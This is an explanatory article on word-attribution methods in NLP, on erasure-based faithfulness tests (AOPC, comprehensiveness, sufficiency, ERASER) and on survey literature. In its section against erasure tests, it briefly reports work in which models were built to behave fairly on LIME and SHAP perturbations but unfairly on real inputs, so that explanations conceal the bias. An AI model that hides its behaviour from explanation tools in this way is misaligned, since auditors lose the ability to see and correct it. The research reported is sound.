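# Surveys of interpretability in natural language processing, and the use of word removal as ground truth for attribution methods

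## What attribution scores are and how removing words tests them

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. In natural language processing, the field that builds software for working with text, the parts are usually words, and the scores are often shown as a heat map over a sentence. The methods belong to interpretability, the wider effort to explain what neural networks do. The scores are hard to check because nobody can see directly which words a network used. Researchers have mostly tested them by removing the high-scoring words and observing whether the output changes. Much of the debate about evaluation in this field concerns how far to trust this test.

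People want such scores because they can reveal flaws in a classifier that its accuracy does not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The attributions for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

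### What the models output

Text classifiers and generative language models both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They first turn each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that later layers combine and transform. A classifier then returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative" on a film review. A generative model returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

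An attribution method explains a single number, which for a classifier is normally the score of one label. For a model that generates text, it can be the probability of one next token, so each output word gets its own heat map. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew such maps for a network trained to reproduce its input sentence. Early in a sentence, the matching input word had most of the weight. Later, when the network produced "boring", the words "plot" and "is" that it had just produced had more weight than "boring" in the input.

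An attribution method returns a list of numbers, one per token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of input i to the prediction, relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zero embeddings. It matters because attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

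### The main methods

Write f(x) for the score under explanation and xᵢ for the embedding of token i. The gradient method scores a token by how fast the output changes when its embedding shifts slightly:

gradientᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

Scoring words by their gradients takes little computation, but it can mislead. Li and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradients highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive, so it must have used words that the gradients did not highlight.

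Gradient times input multiplies that rate of change by the embedding itself:

gradient × inputᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ · xᵢ

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity from saliency. Plain gradients measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Gradient times input measures saliency, which is the effect of the word actually present.

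Many implementations return one score per dimension of the embedding, and these must be combined into one score per word. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared taking the mean with taking the root of the summed squares, which discards the sign. They measured how well a model's attributions for an English sentence agreed with those for its translations. For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 using the mean and 0.72 using the root of the summed squares. A method's scores therefore depend on how the dimensions are combined.

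Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs a specific defect. Take the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit for an output that x alone produced. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

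IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function with baseline 0, this gives 1, the whole change in its output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over about 20 to 300 steps.

Leave-one-out needs no calculus. It erases one token, runs the model again and records the fall:

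leave-one-outᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. The experimenter has to choose a removal rule, which sets whether a word is deleted or replaced with a mask token or a vector of zeros.

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, erases many words at once. It generates thousands of copies of the text with random subsets of words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

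Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a thinned-out copy and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients of g are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity. The linear model has to match the classifier near this one text, and it may be wrong everywhere else.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine putting the words into an empty text one at a time and noting how much the output rises when word i arrives. The rise depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival:

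φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among methods whose explanation is a sum of one term per feature, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the output; absent features must score zero; and a feature's score must not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same. LIME with its usual settings does not meet all three, though Lundberg and Lee found a weighting π under which it returns Shapley values. The number of sets doubles with each added word, so programs sample them.

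Even careful attribution methods can disagree on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half of the output to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

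### Faithfulness and plausibility

When attribution methods disagree, choosing between them requires a standard for what makes an attribution good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it even though it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

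Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, so they identified the assumptions that would justify the tests researchers had run. Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should be similar for near-identical inputs that get the same output. Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of translations relies on this idea.

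Testing attribution scores by removing words depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning and that different parts contribute independently of each other. If both are true, anyone can check a heat map by erasing words, since the decision should change when high-scoring words are erased and stay the same when low-scoring ones are. The test relies mostly on independence, which language gives little reason to believe. For example, the contribution of "not" depends on the words that follow it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption as one that researchers use, without endorsing it.

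Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for evaluation were stricter than most practice at the time. Researchers should state whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion of the explanation, since people who could judge its faithfulness would already know how the model works and would not need it. These tests should not rely on human-provided correct labels either, because wrong predictions have reasons too. Researchers should hold models advertised as "inherently interpretable" to the same standard. They also should not treat better user performance with explanations as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will soon perform better with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

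They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. They ask for graded measures that could show when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### How erasure became both a method and a test

The test came from image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heat maps of pixels. They ranked the regions of an image by score, overwrote the top region, a square of nine by nine pixels, with random values, recorded the classifier's output, and moved on to the next region until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. A good ranking should make the output collapse early. Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve,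 or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), summed over k = 0, …, L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the result is averaged over all images. On three collections of 5,040 images each, layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC. This method passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, keeping the total unchanged. On one collection, a random order of regions scored higher than gradient heat maps.

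Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the procedure to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Their network sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection by topic with about 80% accuracy, and they deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. They first deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the highest-scoring words. Accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation, more slowly with squared gradients, and slowest with random deletion. They then deleted words from misclassified posts, starting with the lowest-scoring words. Relevance propagation gives negative scores to words that are evidence against a topic, and deleting those words raised accuracy. Squared gradients are never negative, and their lowest-scoring words mattered less than words picked at random, so deleting them did little to correct the errors. The same group's follow-up,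 *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), repeated the deletions on three networks.

At the end of the same year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the same operation as the explanation itself. They erased a word, a dimension of an embedding or a unit inside the network, and defined its importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over the examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled for sentiment, "greatest" scored 9.5 in their most accurate network and 0.7 in their least accurate one. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. "Revelatory" had the most negative score because of the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label is negative.

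Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, since removing a single word might not be enough. Finding the exact set would require trying every combination, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose which words to erase. The network received a reward for changing the label, and the reward was smaller the more words it erased. On hotel reviews, it picked out phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service.

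Both lines of work fall short of the later guidelines. Arras and colleagues computed relevance for the true topic, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky scored the correct label, so both used human labels in a procedure meant to describe the model. The main evidence that erasure found the right words was that "masterpiece" and "dreadful" look like the right words, which is evidence of plausibility. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova listed erasure among the attribution methods and noted that researchers also used it to evaluate the others. Researchers have disputed whether this makes the test circular.

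### ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is the benchmark that made erasure routine. It combines seven English datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer, called rationales, but did not score them individually.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average tokens | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a medical trial report that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome? | 7,958 | 4,761 | not measured |
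| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 6,363 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | 97,957 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Reading questions that need several sentences | 24,029 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common sense | 8,733 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither? | 911,938 | 16 | 0.74 |

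A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For CoS-E, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that crowd workers created the rationales by highlighting the words in a question that justify the correct answer. The workers never saw a model, so overlap with their highlights measures only plausibility, which is how DeYoung and colleagues present it.

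For faithfulness they propose two measures that need no human rationale. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the text x, and let r be the rationale, the words that some method has marked as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the words that supposedly drove the prediction should lower the model's confidence in it. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should produce nearly the same confidence. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words made the model more confident.

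Attribution methods return scores and not sets, so the scores need a cut-off. One option is to keep as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other adapts AOPC: remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, and combine the falls,

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ ( m(x) − m(x without rₖ) )

where B is the set of five bins and rₖ contains the tokens up to and including bin k. The sum also has a term for removing nothing, which is zero. AOPC sufficiency works the same way with the kept words.

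In the first results, LIME did best on comprehensiveness for six of the seven datasets. On Movie Reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights (the weights with which a network averages over its tokens) and 0.058 for random scores. The methods ranked in nearly the reverse order on agreement with the human rationales, where attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. The highlights that best matched the human ones were therefore not those the model most depended on. One obvious reservation about LIME's success is that it learns its scores from texts with words missing, and comprehensiveness is also measured on such texts. The measures also depend on the model. On Evidence Inference, where the classifier performed poorly, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores, which gives almost no information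 about attention.

DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offered their formulas as a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that a score may drop simply because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network has seen.

### One review, two words

Removing words can give several answers about how much a word matters, even if the model handles damaged text perfectly. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and no other words affect the classifier's prediction. The classifier gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing either word lowers the probability to 0.93, and removing both lowers it to 0.50.

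Leave-one-out gives "great" and "superb" a score of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 each, which suggests that neither word matters. But removing both lowers the model's output by 0.45. If their contributions were independent, as the linearity assumption requires, the drop would be 0.04. Leave-one-out misses the effect because either word keeps the output high when only the other is removed.

Shapley values do reflect it. Adding "great" first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.93, a gain of 0.43. Adding it after "superb" raises the probability by 0.02. The average is 0.225 for each word, and the two scores sum to the full 0.45. LIME's linear model also gives 0.225 per word when it weights the four versions of the review equally, but its scores get closer to 0.02 as it puts more weight on versions close to the original.

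Suppose the rationale is just the word "great". The model still outputs 0.93 when it sees only that word, so sufficiency is 0.02, which is close to ideal. It also outputs 0.93 when "great" is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 too, which is close to worthless. Neither score is a measurement error, because "great" is almost enough for the prediction, but so are the other words without it.

The choice affects which method wins a comparison. If removing a third word, "film", always lowers the model's output by 0.03 regardless of the other words, leave-one-out ranks "film" above both adjectives. Deleting "film" and then "great" produces falls of 0.03 and 0.05, for an AOPC of 0.027 over two deletions. Shapley values rank the adjectives on top, and deleting those produces falls of 0.02 and 0.47 − 0.02 = 0.45, for an AOPC of 0.157. Both rankings come from removing words, but the Shapley ranking's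 AOPC is almost six times higher because AOPC deletes words cumulatively and leave-one-out never does.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) have since proved that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can not only differ in size but also rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They conclude that the phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" does not specify which behaviour an explanation is about, and that anyone choosing a measure must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. For example, a lender who must tell an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal cannot use the formulas to justify the choice of measure.

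## What the surveys of 2019 to 2024 cover, from probing to faithful explanation

Six broad surveys of this literature appeared between 2018 and 2024. They deal mainly with task-trained models, which are networks trained for one job, such as translating sentences or labelling reviews. The surveys define the limits of the subject differently and group the same methods under different headings, but their writers agree that the field has no settled way to check whether an explanation is right.

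### What a model encodes, and why it gave an output

Before neural networks became standard, language software often relied on features that people had designed, such as parts of speech, and a researcher could in principle look up how much weight the system gave to each. A neural network takes in embeddings and returns an answer, with no such list of features and weights. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018; final version 2019), Belinkov and Glass therefore first asked what linguistic information networks capture. They sort the answers by method, linguistic phenomenon and the part of the network studied.

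The usual method is probing. Researchers train a network on a task, freeze its weights, run it on linguistically annotated text and record its internal states. They then train a small classifier to predict the annotations from those states, and take its accuracy as a sign of how much linguistic information the states contain. Shi and colleagues (2016) did this with two translation models, English to French and English to German. A logistic regression could predict a good deal of syntactic information from the hidden states, with local features in the lower layer and more abstract ones in the upper.

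A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Belinkov and Glass cite Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017), who could predict tense from a translation model's sentence encodings about 90% of the time, although only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Belinkov and Glass write that most of this work measures correlation and may not measure how encoding a property affects the output. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) made some progress by adjusting hidden activations to correct a probe's predictions of number agreement. This improved accuracy on agreement, and the effect lasted through the sentence, but they did not report how the change affected the model's overall quality.

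Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch use this caveat to set the scope of their survey, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2022; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2024). They distinguish what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction, and review only work on the second question, leaving the first to Belinkov and Glass. They cite an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) in which language models encoded tense and number even though the task's labels depended on neither. Lyu and colleagues conclude that findings about what a model knows are correlational, so a claim about causes needs a faithful explanation.

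The divide also helps explain why attribution methods are much harder to evaluate than probes. Researchers can check a probe's predictions against linguists' annotations, of verb tense for example, but they have no annotations of which words a network relied on.

### Six surveys side by side

The other four surveys mostly cover why models produce their outputs, but they differ in scope. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviews conference papers on how a model arrives at its result. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) covers local methods, which explain a single decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) includes only post-hoc methods, which explain a model after its training. *On the Explainability of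 Natural Language Processing Deep Models* (El Zini and Awad, 2022) has the widest scope, from word embeddings to individual decisions.

| Survey | Question | How it sorts the work | What it leaves out | On evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | What linguistic information do networks capture? | By theme, then by method, phenomenon and network component | Most work on explaining single predictions | Often limited or qualitative |
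| Danilevsky and colleagues | How can an end user understand a model's result? | Local or global; self-explaining or post-hoc; technique, operation and visualisation | Studies of a model's behaviour in general | Little agreement; counts for 50 papers |
| Luo and colleagues | Why did the model make this one decision? | Feature importance, natural-language explanation, probing | Global methods; example-based explanations | Four dimensions: faithfulness, stability, comprehensibility, trustworthiness |
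| Madsen and colleagues | How do explanations communicate, and how have researchers validated them? | Form of the explanation against the information it needs | Models interpretable by design | No consensus; notes on each method |
| El Zini and Awad | What explains embeddings, inner workings and decisions? | By design or post-hoc; input, processing or output; tied to one architecture or not | Methods specific to images | Review of metrics and datasets |
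| Lyu and colleagues | Why did the model give this output, and is the explanation faithful? | Five families, compared on five properties | What a model encodes; new experiments | Six kinds of test, three recommended |

Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles of papers at four major conferences from 2013 to 2019 for words such as "interpretability". They found 107 papers, 50 of which were about how a model reaches its result. Of those 50, 46 explain single predictions and four explain a model as a whole. El Zini and Awad object to the figure of four and cover more than 50 papers that they say the earlier survey missed. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because Danilevsky and colleagues had set aside work on a model's general behaviour, which includes many studies of embeddings and hidden states.

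One such line of work tries to make embeddings readable. In an ordinary embedding, the same dimension is active for words of unrelated types, so the dimension has no meaning of its own. Murphy and colleagues (2012) derived embeddings in which most values are zero and words that share an active dimension are more closely related in meaning. El Zini and Awad also describe a problem with heat maps over text. A word combines a part of speech, a meaning and the context before it, so highlighting the word doesn't show which of these the model used.

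Madsen and colleagues arrange the methods they survey in a grid. The rows order methods by how abstract their explanations are, from highlighted tokens to general rules, and the columns by how much of the model they need, from only its outputs to all its weights. They argue that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less accurately.

### Where integrated gradients belong

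Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a baseline to the input, is classified differently in almost every taxonomy, as are erasure and probing.

| Survey | Integrated gradients | Erasure or LIME | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Visualisation | "Other methods" | The main theme |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | An improvement on plain gradients, which serve feature importance | Surrogate models | Outside the scope |
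| Luo and colleagues | "Attribution methods" | Input perturbation | A kind of local explanation |
| Madsen and colleagues | Input features, from gradients | Input features, from outputs and data | A kind of global explanation |
| El Zini and Awad | Output level | Output level | Processing level |
| Lyu and colleagues | Backpropagation-based methods | Counterfactual intervention | Outside the scope |

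Madsen and colleagues put integrated gradients and LIME in the same row because both score each token, while Lyu and colleagues put them in different families because integrated gradients differentiates the model and LIME alters the input. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader comparing the surveys has to know which property each survey uses to group methods. Lyu and colleagues complain that many taxonomies do not state this property. Some list "example-based", "local" and "global" as three classes of explanation, though an explanation by example can also be local. Lyu and colleagues compare their own families by when the explanation arises, how much access to the model it needs, whether it covers one input or all of them, what units it uses and what form it takes.

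Terminology also causes confusion. Luo and colleagues reserve "attribution methods" for techniques that use gradients or hidden states, which excludes leave-one-out and LIME. They also write that attribution methods hardly consider faithfulness compared with perturbation, attention and rationales. This is hard to reconcile with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues derived from explicit conditions that an attribution must satisfy.

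If erasure is one family of explanation methods among several, a researcher who scores gradients by erasure is judging one explanation method by another. Luo and colleagues' survey discusses erasure both as an explanation method and as a test of other methods. Under input perturbation, they report doubts about LIME's faithfulness when the altered texts are unlike the originals. Under attention, they describe erasing the attended words as a way to verify that attention weights are faithful.

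### How the reviewed papers checked their explanations

Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed 50 papers and found that 32 had no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of a few examples that agree with intuition. Twelve compared explanations with ground-truth data, and nine used human judges. The figures add up to more than 50 because some papers fall into more than one group.

In that count, "ground truth" means only explanations that people wrote or marked, and the papers measured how closely the model's explanations matched them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a test of plausibility. The human evaluations were small, with one to 25 judges, and many papers did not state which quality they were evaluating. Erasure appears in this part of the survey only as a specialised check on attention weights. Danilevsky and colleagues end by asking researchers to be more critical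 about whether a claimed explanation is faithful.

Madsen and colleagues give no totals, but they record how the inventors of each method justified it. They use three terms from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Functionally-grounded evaluation tests faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model. Human-grounded evaluation tests whether people can use the explanation in a simple task, such as predicting what the model will do next. Application-grounded evaluation, which is rare in research on language models, takes place where the system will be used, for instance by measuring whether explanations improve survival rates in a hospital.

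The evidence differs by method. The main argument for plain gradients is that the gradient equals the weight in a linear model, which guarantees nothing about a non-linear one. Integrated gradients are justified by axioms, and in later tests on text, their faithfulness depended on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew, and also asked non-experts to use it to pick the better of two classifiers. Lundberg and Lee gave a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values and compared the scores with importance ratings made by people. Anchors, a later method that returns a short list of words sufficient to determine the prediction, was tested in a user study similar to LIME's.

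None of this evidence allows a comparison between methods, because each was tested differently. Madsen and colleagues contrast this with adversarial examples, small rewordings that cause a model to err, where it is enough to confirm that the prediction changed and that the new text still paraphrases the old one. For scores on input tokens, they found little consensus on what faithfulness is or how to measure it. They want researchers to keep trying to measure it, but to concentrate more on establishing its basic requirements.

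### Six kinds of faithfulness test

Lyu and colleagues review more than 110 explanation methods in five families, which they illustrate with a short movie review that a model labels positive, "This movie is great. I love it." Similarity-based methods find training examples that the model represents similarly, such as "The movie is awesome". Researchers who analyse model-internal structures might plot attention weights and find the highest on "great" and "love". Backpropagation-based methods work back from the output to score each token. Counterfactual intervention means masking "great", or replacing it with "OK", and running the model again. Self-explanatory models produce a reason with the label, such as a sentence that cites "great" and "love".

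They decline to say which family of methods is most faithful, because the methods within each family vary too much and there is no accepted standard for ranking them. Instead, they examine the tests of faithfulness, which they sort into six kinds.

**Axiomatic evaluation** checks a method against conditions that a faithful explanation should meet. For example, the scores should change when someone randomises the model's weights, and removing a word with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the label (polarity consistency). Lyu and colleagues reject one well-known axiom, implementation invariance, under which any two models that always give the same outputs must receive identical explanations. Two models can reach the same outputs by different steps, as different sorting algorithms do, and faithful explanations of them should reflect that difference. They accept the other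 axioms as sanity checks, with reservations. For instance, testing polarity consistency requires erasing words, so it has the same weaknesses as erasure.

**Predictive power evaluation** tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output on new examples. Sometimes a simple rule can make the prediction. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) added up the importance scores for a feature and compared the sum with a threshold. Otherwise the prediction comes from a simulator, which is a second model or a person, and the explanation may reveal the answer. If a system must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and its written explanation contains "not", the label is very likely "contradiction". An explanation could even consist of the label alone. To address this, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) show explanations to the simulator during training and withhold them during the test.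 Human simulators may also fail because the explanation is hard to follow, or may substitute their own view of the right answer. Lyu and colleagues recommend this kind of test when the simulator is a model or when no simulator is needed.

**Robustness evaluation** tests whether near-identical inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. It suits images, where a researcher can alter pixels invisibly. In text, replacing a word with a synonym may change the model's internal representation considerably, and adding noise to an embedding may produce a vector that corresponds to no word. The test also assumes that a model reasons alike about similar inputs. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. If the model recognises the cat by its body in one and by its ears in the other, a faithful explanation should change too. They do not recommend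 robustness as a measure of faithfulness, though stable explanations are easier for people to understand. The same objection applies to Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of attributions across translations.

**White-box evaluation** compares an explanation with an answer the experimenter already knows. The answer can come from a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, or from a task whose design controls which features matter. Researchers have used digit-counting tasks, documents stitched together so that only one sentence is relevant to the label, and ordinary datasets with a planted shortcut. LIME recovered 90% of the important features when Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to interpretable models. Lyu and colleagues recommend these tests but note that the settings are simpler than real ones and that success in them may not carry over.

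**Human perception evaluation** measures how well an explanation agrees with what people consider important. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Lyu and colleagues treat this only as a test of plausibility.

They use the term "perturbation-based evaluation" for erasure tests, including AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They acknowledge that researchers widely use these tests for images and text, but they do not recommend them.

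### The case against erasure tests

Part of their case concerns independence, the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified and that the review containing "great" and "superb" violates.

Lyu and colleagues also raise the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, which they consider more serious for text than for images because deleting a word can leave a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless, while deleting a pixel barely changes an image. Explanation methods that rely on erasure have the same weakness. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that behave well on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's approximation of Shapley values) generate but unfairly on real ones, so the explanations conceal the bias. Madsen and colleagues add that SHAP requires a model for which masked text is a valid input, which is not true of every language model.

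The known fixes also have problems. Hooker and colleagues (2019) retrained image classifiers after removing the important features from the training data, but the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. Yin and colleagues (2022) kept the words and shifted their embeddings slightly in the direction that would most disturb the model, which should have a stronger effect when the word is important. Lyu and colleagues point out that embeddings are not evenly spaced. If one token has 100 neighbours within a certain distance and another has ten, a shift of the same size is more likely to push the second into a region with no real words.

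The "most fundamental" assumption, in their view, is that a perturbation test takes another explanation method as its ground truth. The test scores an attribution by what happens when words disappear, which is exactly what erasure methods report. They cite Ju and colleagues (2022), who observed that AOPC reduces to leave-one-out under constraints on the number of features. The simplest case is a test that deletes one word, w:

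AOPC = ½ × ( f(x) − f(x without w) )

Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal changes the model's output most. When word removal is also the ground truth, by definition no other method can score higher, regardless of how the model reached its output.

With more deletions the identity no longer holds, and leave-one-out can even score worse than another method, as in the earlier example, where its ranking had a far lower AOPC than the ranking by Shapley values. A broader form of the objection still applies, because the method that best predicts the effects of removal still scores highest. Zhou and Shah (2022) made this explicit by using sufficiency and comprehensiveness to produce explanations as well as to measure them. They used beam search, which extends several promising candidates at once, to look directly for the words that give the best score. Lyu and colleagues do not think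 this discredits the two measures, since the explanations found by search also did reasonably well on several others.

How damaging the circularity is depends on what an explanation is supposed to show. Lyu and colleagues describe their subject as a causal question, and they introduce counterfactual intervention with the idea that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Someone who accepts that definition can reply that removal defines "importance" and that the other methods approximate it. But this reply does not settle whether to remove words one at a time or in groups, or what to put in their place, and different choices give different ground truths for the same model and text.

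### What a passed test establishes

Lyu and colleagues recommend axiomatic, white-box and predictive power evaluation, preferably more than one for each method. Most of these tests check only necessary conditions, so passing more of them justifies more confidence but doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A method that violates a sound axiom is unfaithful, but one that satisfies every axiom on the list may still misdescribe the model. In white-box evaluation, a method fails if it misses a feature the experimenter knows to be decisive, but finding that feature shows success only in that artificial setting. In tests of predictive power, an explanation that points to a different output from the model's is suspect, but one that leaks the label predicts the output perfectly without revealing anything about how the model reached it.

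Lyu and colleagues also advise researchers to define faithfulness before the evaluation rather than let the chosen metric define it. Researchers should state a test's assumptions and the cases where these fail. They should also separate faults in the model from faults in the explanation, since an erratic explanation may accurately describe an erratic model. The quality of the tests themselves had received little study, and Lyu and colleagues knew of only one systematic comparison of faithfulness metrics, by Chan, Kong and Liang (2022).

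Their own survey shows how hard it is to do without erasure. They take the word deletions of Arras and colleagues as evidence that layer-wise relevance propagation is more faithful than plain gradients, and they count the good results of several backpropagation-based methods on perturbation tests among the strengths of that family. They also note that most methods in the family were proposed without any test of faithfulness, so for many attribution methods the only evidence available in practice came from erasure.

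## What the surveys of large language models cover, and how they treat evaluation

Unlike a classifier trained for one task, a large language model answers almost any request in free text and will explain its answer if asked. Surveys written since 2023 therefore cover explanations that the model writes and studies of the network's internal parts, as well as heat maps over words. The tests for heat maps have changed much less than the range of topics the surveys cover.

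### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the literature by how people adapt a model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers train a model on a large body of unlabelled text, then on labelled examples of one task. This works well for models of up to about a billion parameters, such as Google's BERT. In the prompting paradigm, used with models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, the user describes the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model needs no further training.

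Word-level attribution is one of four ways to explain a single prediction under the first paradigm. For prompted models, explanation mostly means chain-of-thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer, along with research on why models produce false statements and how they learn from examples in a prompt. One reason for the shift is that integrated gradients and SHAP need many runs of the model for each explanation, which takes a lot of computation with billions of parameters. *From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) also calls SHAP less practical at this scale.

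Researchers have also removed words from prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin and colleagues (2023) deleted different parts of the written instructions for a task. Performance dropped substantially only when they deleted the information about the output labels. T5-XL, a Google model, did as well or better on held-out data after an automatic procedure removed 60% of the tokens from the instructions. The experiment shows which parts of an instruction help the model across many inputs, but not which words led to any one output.

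### Inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute and how they combine to produce an output. Researchers usually study features, which are recognisable properties of the input that the network's activations encode, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one task.

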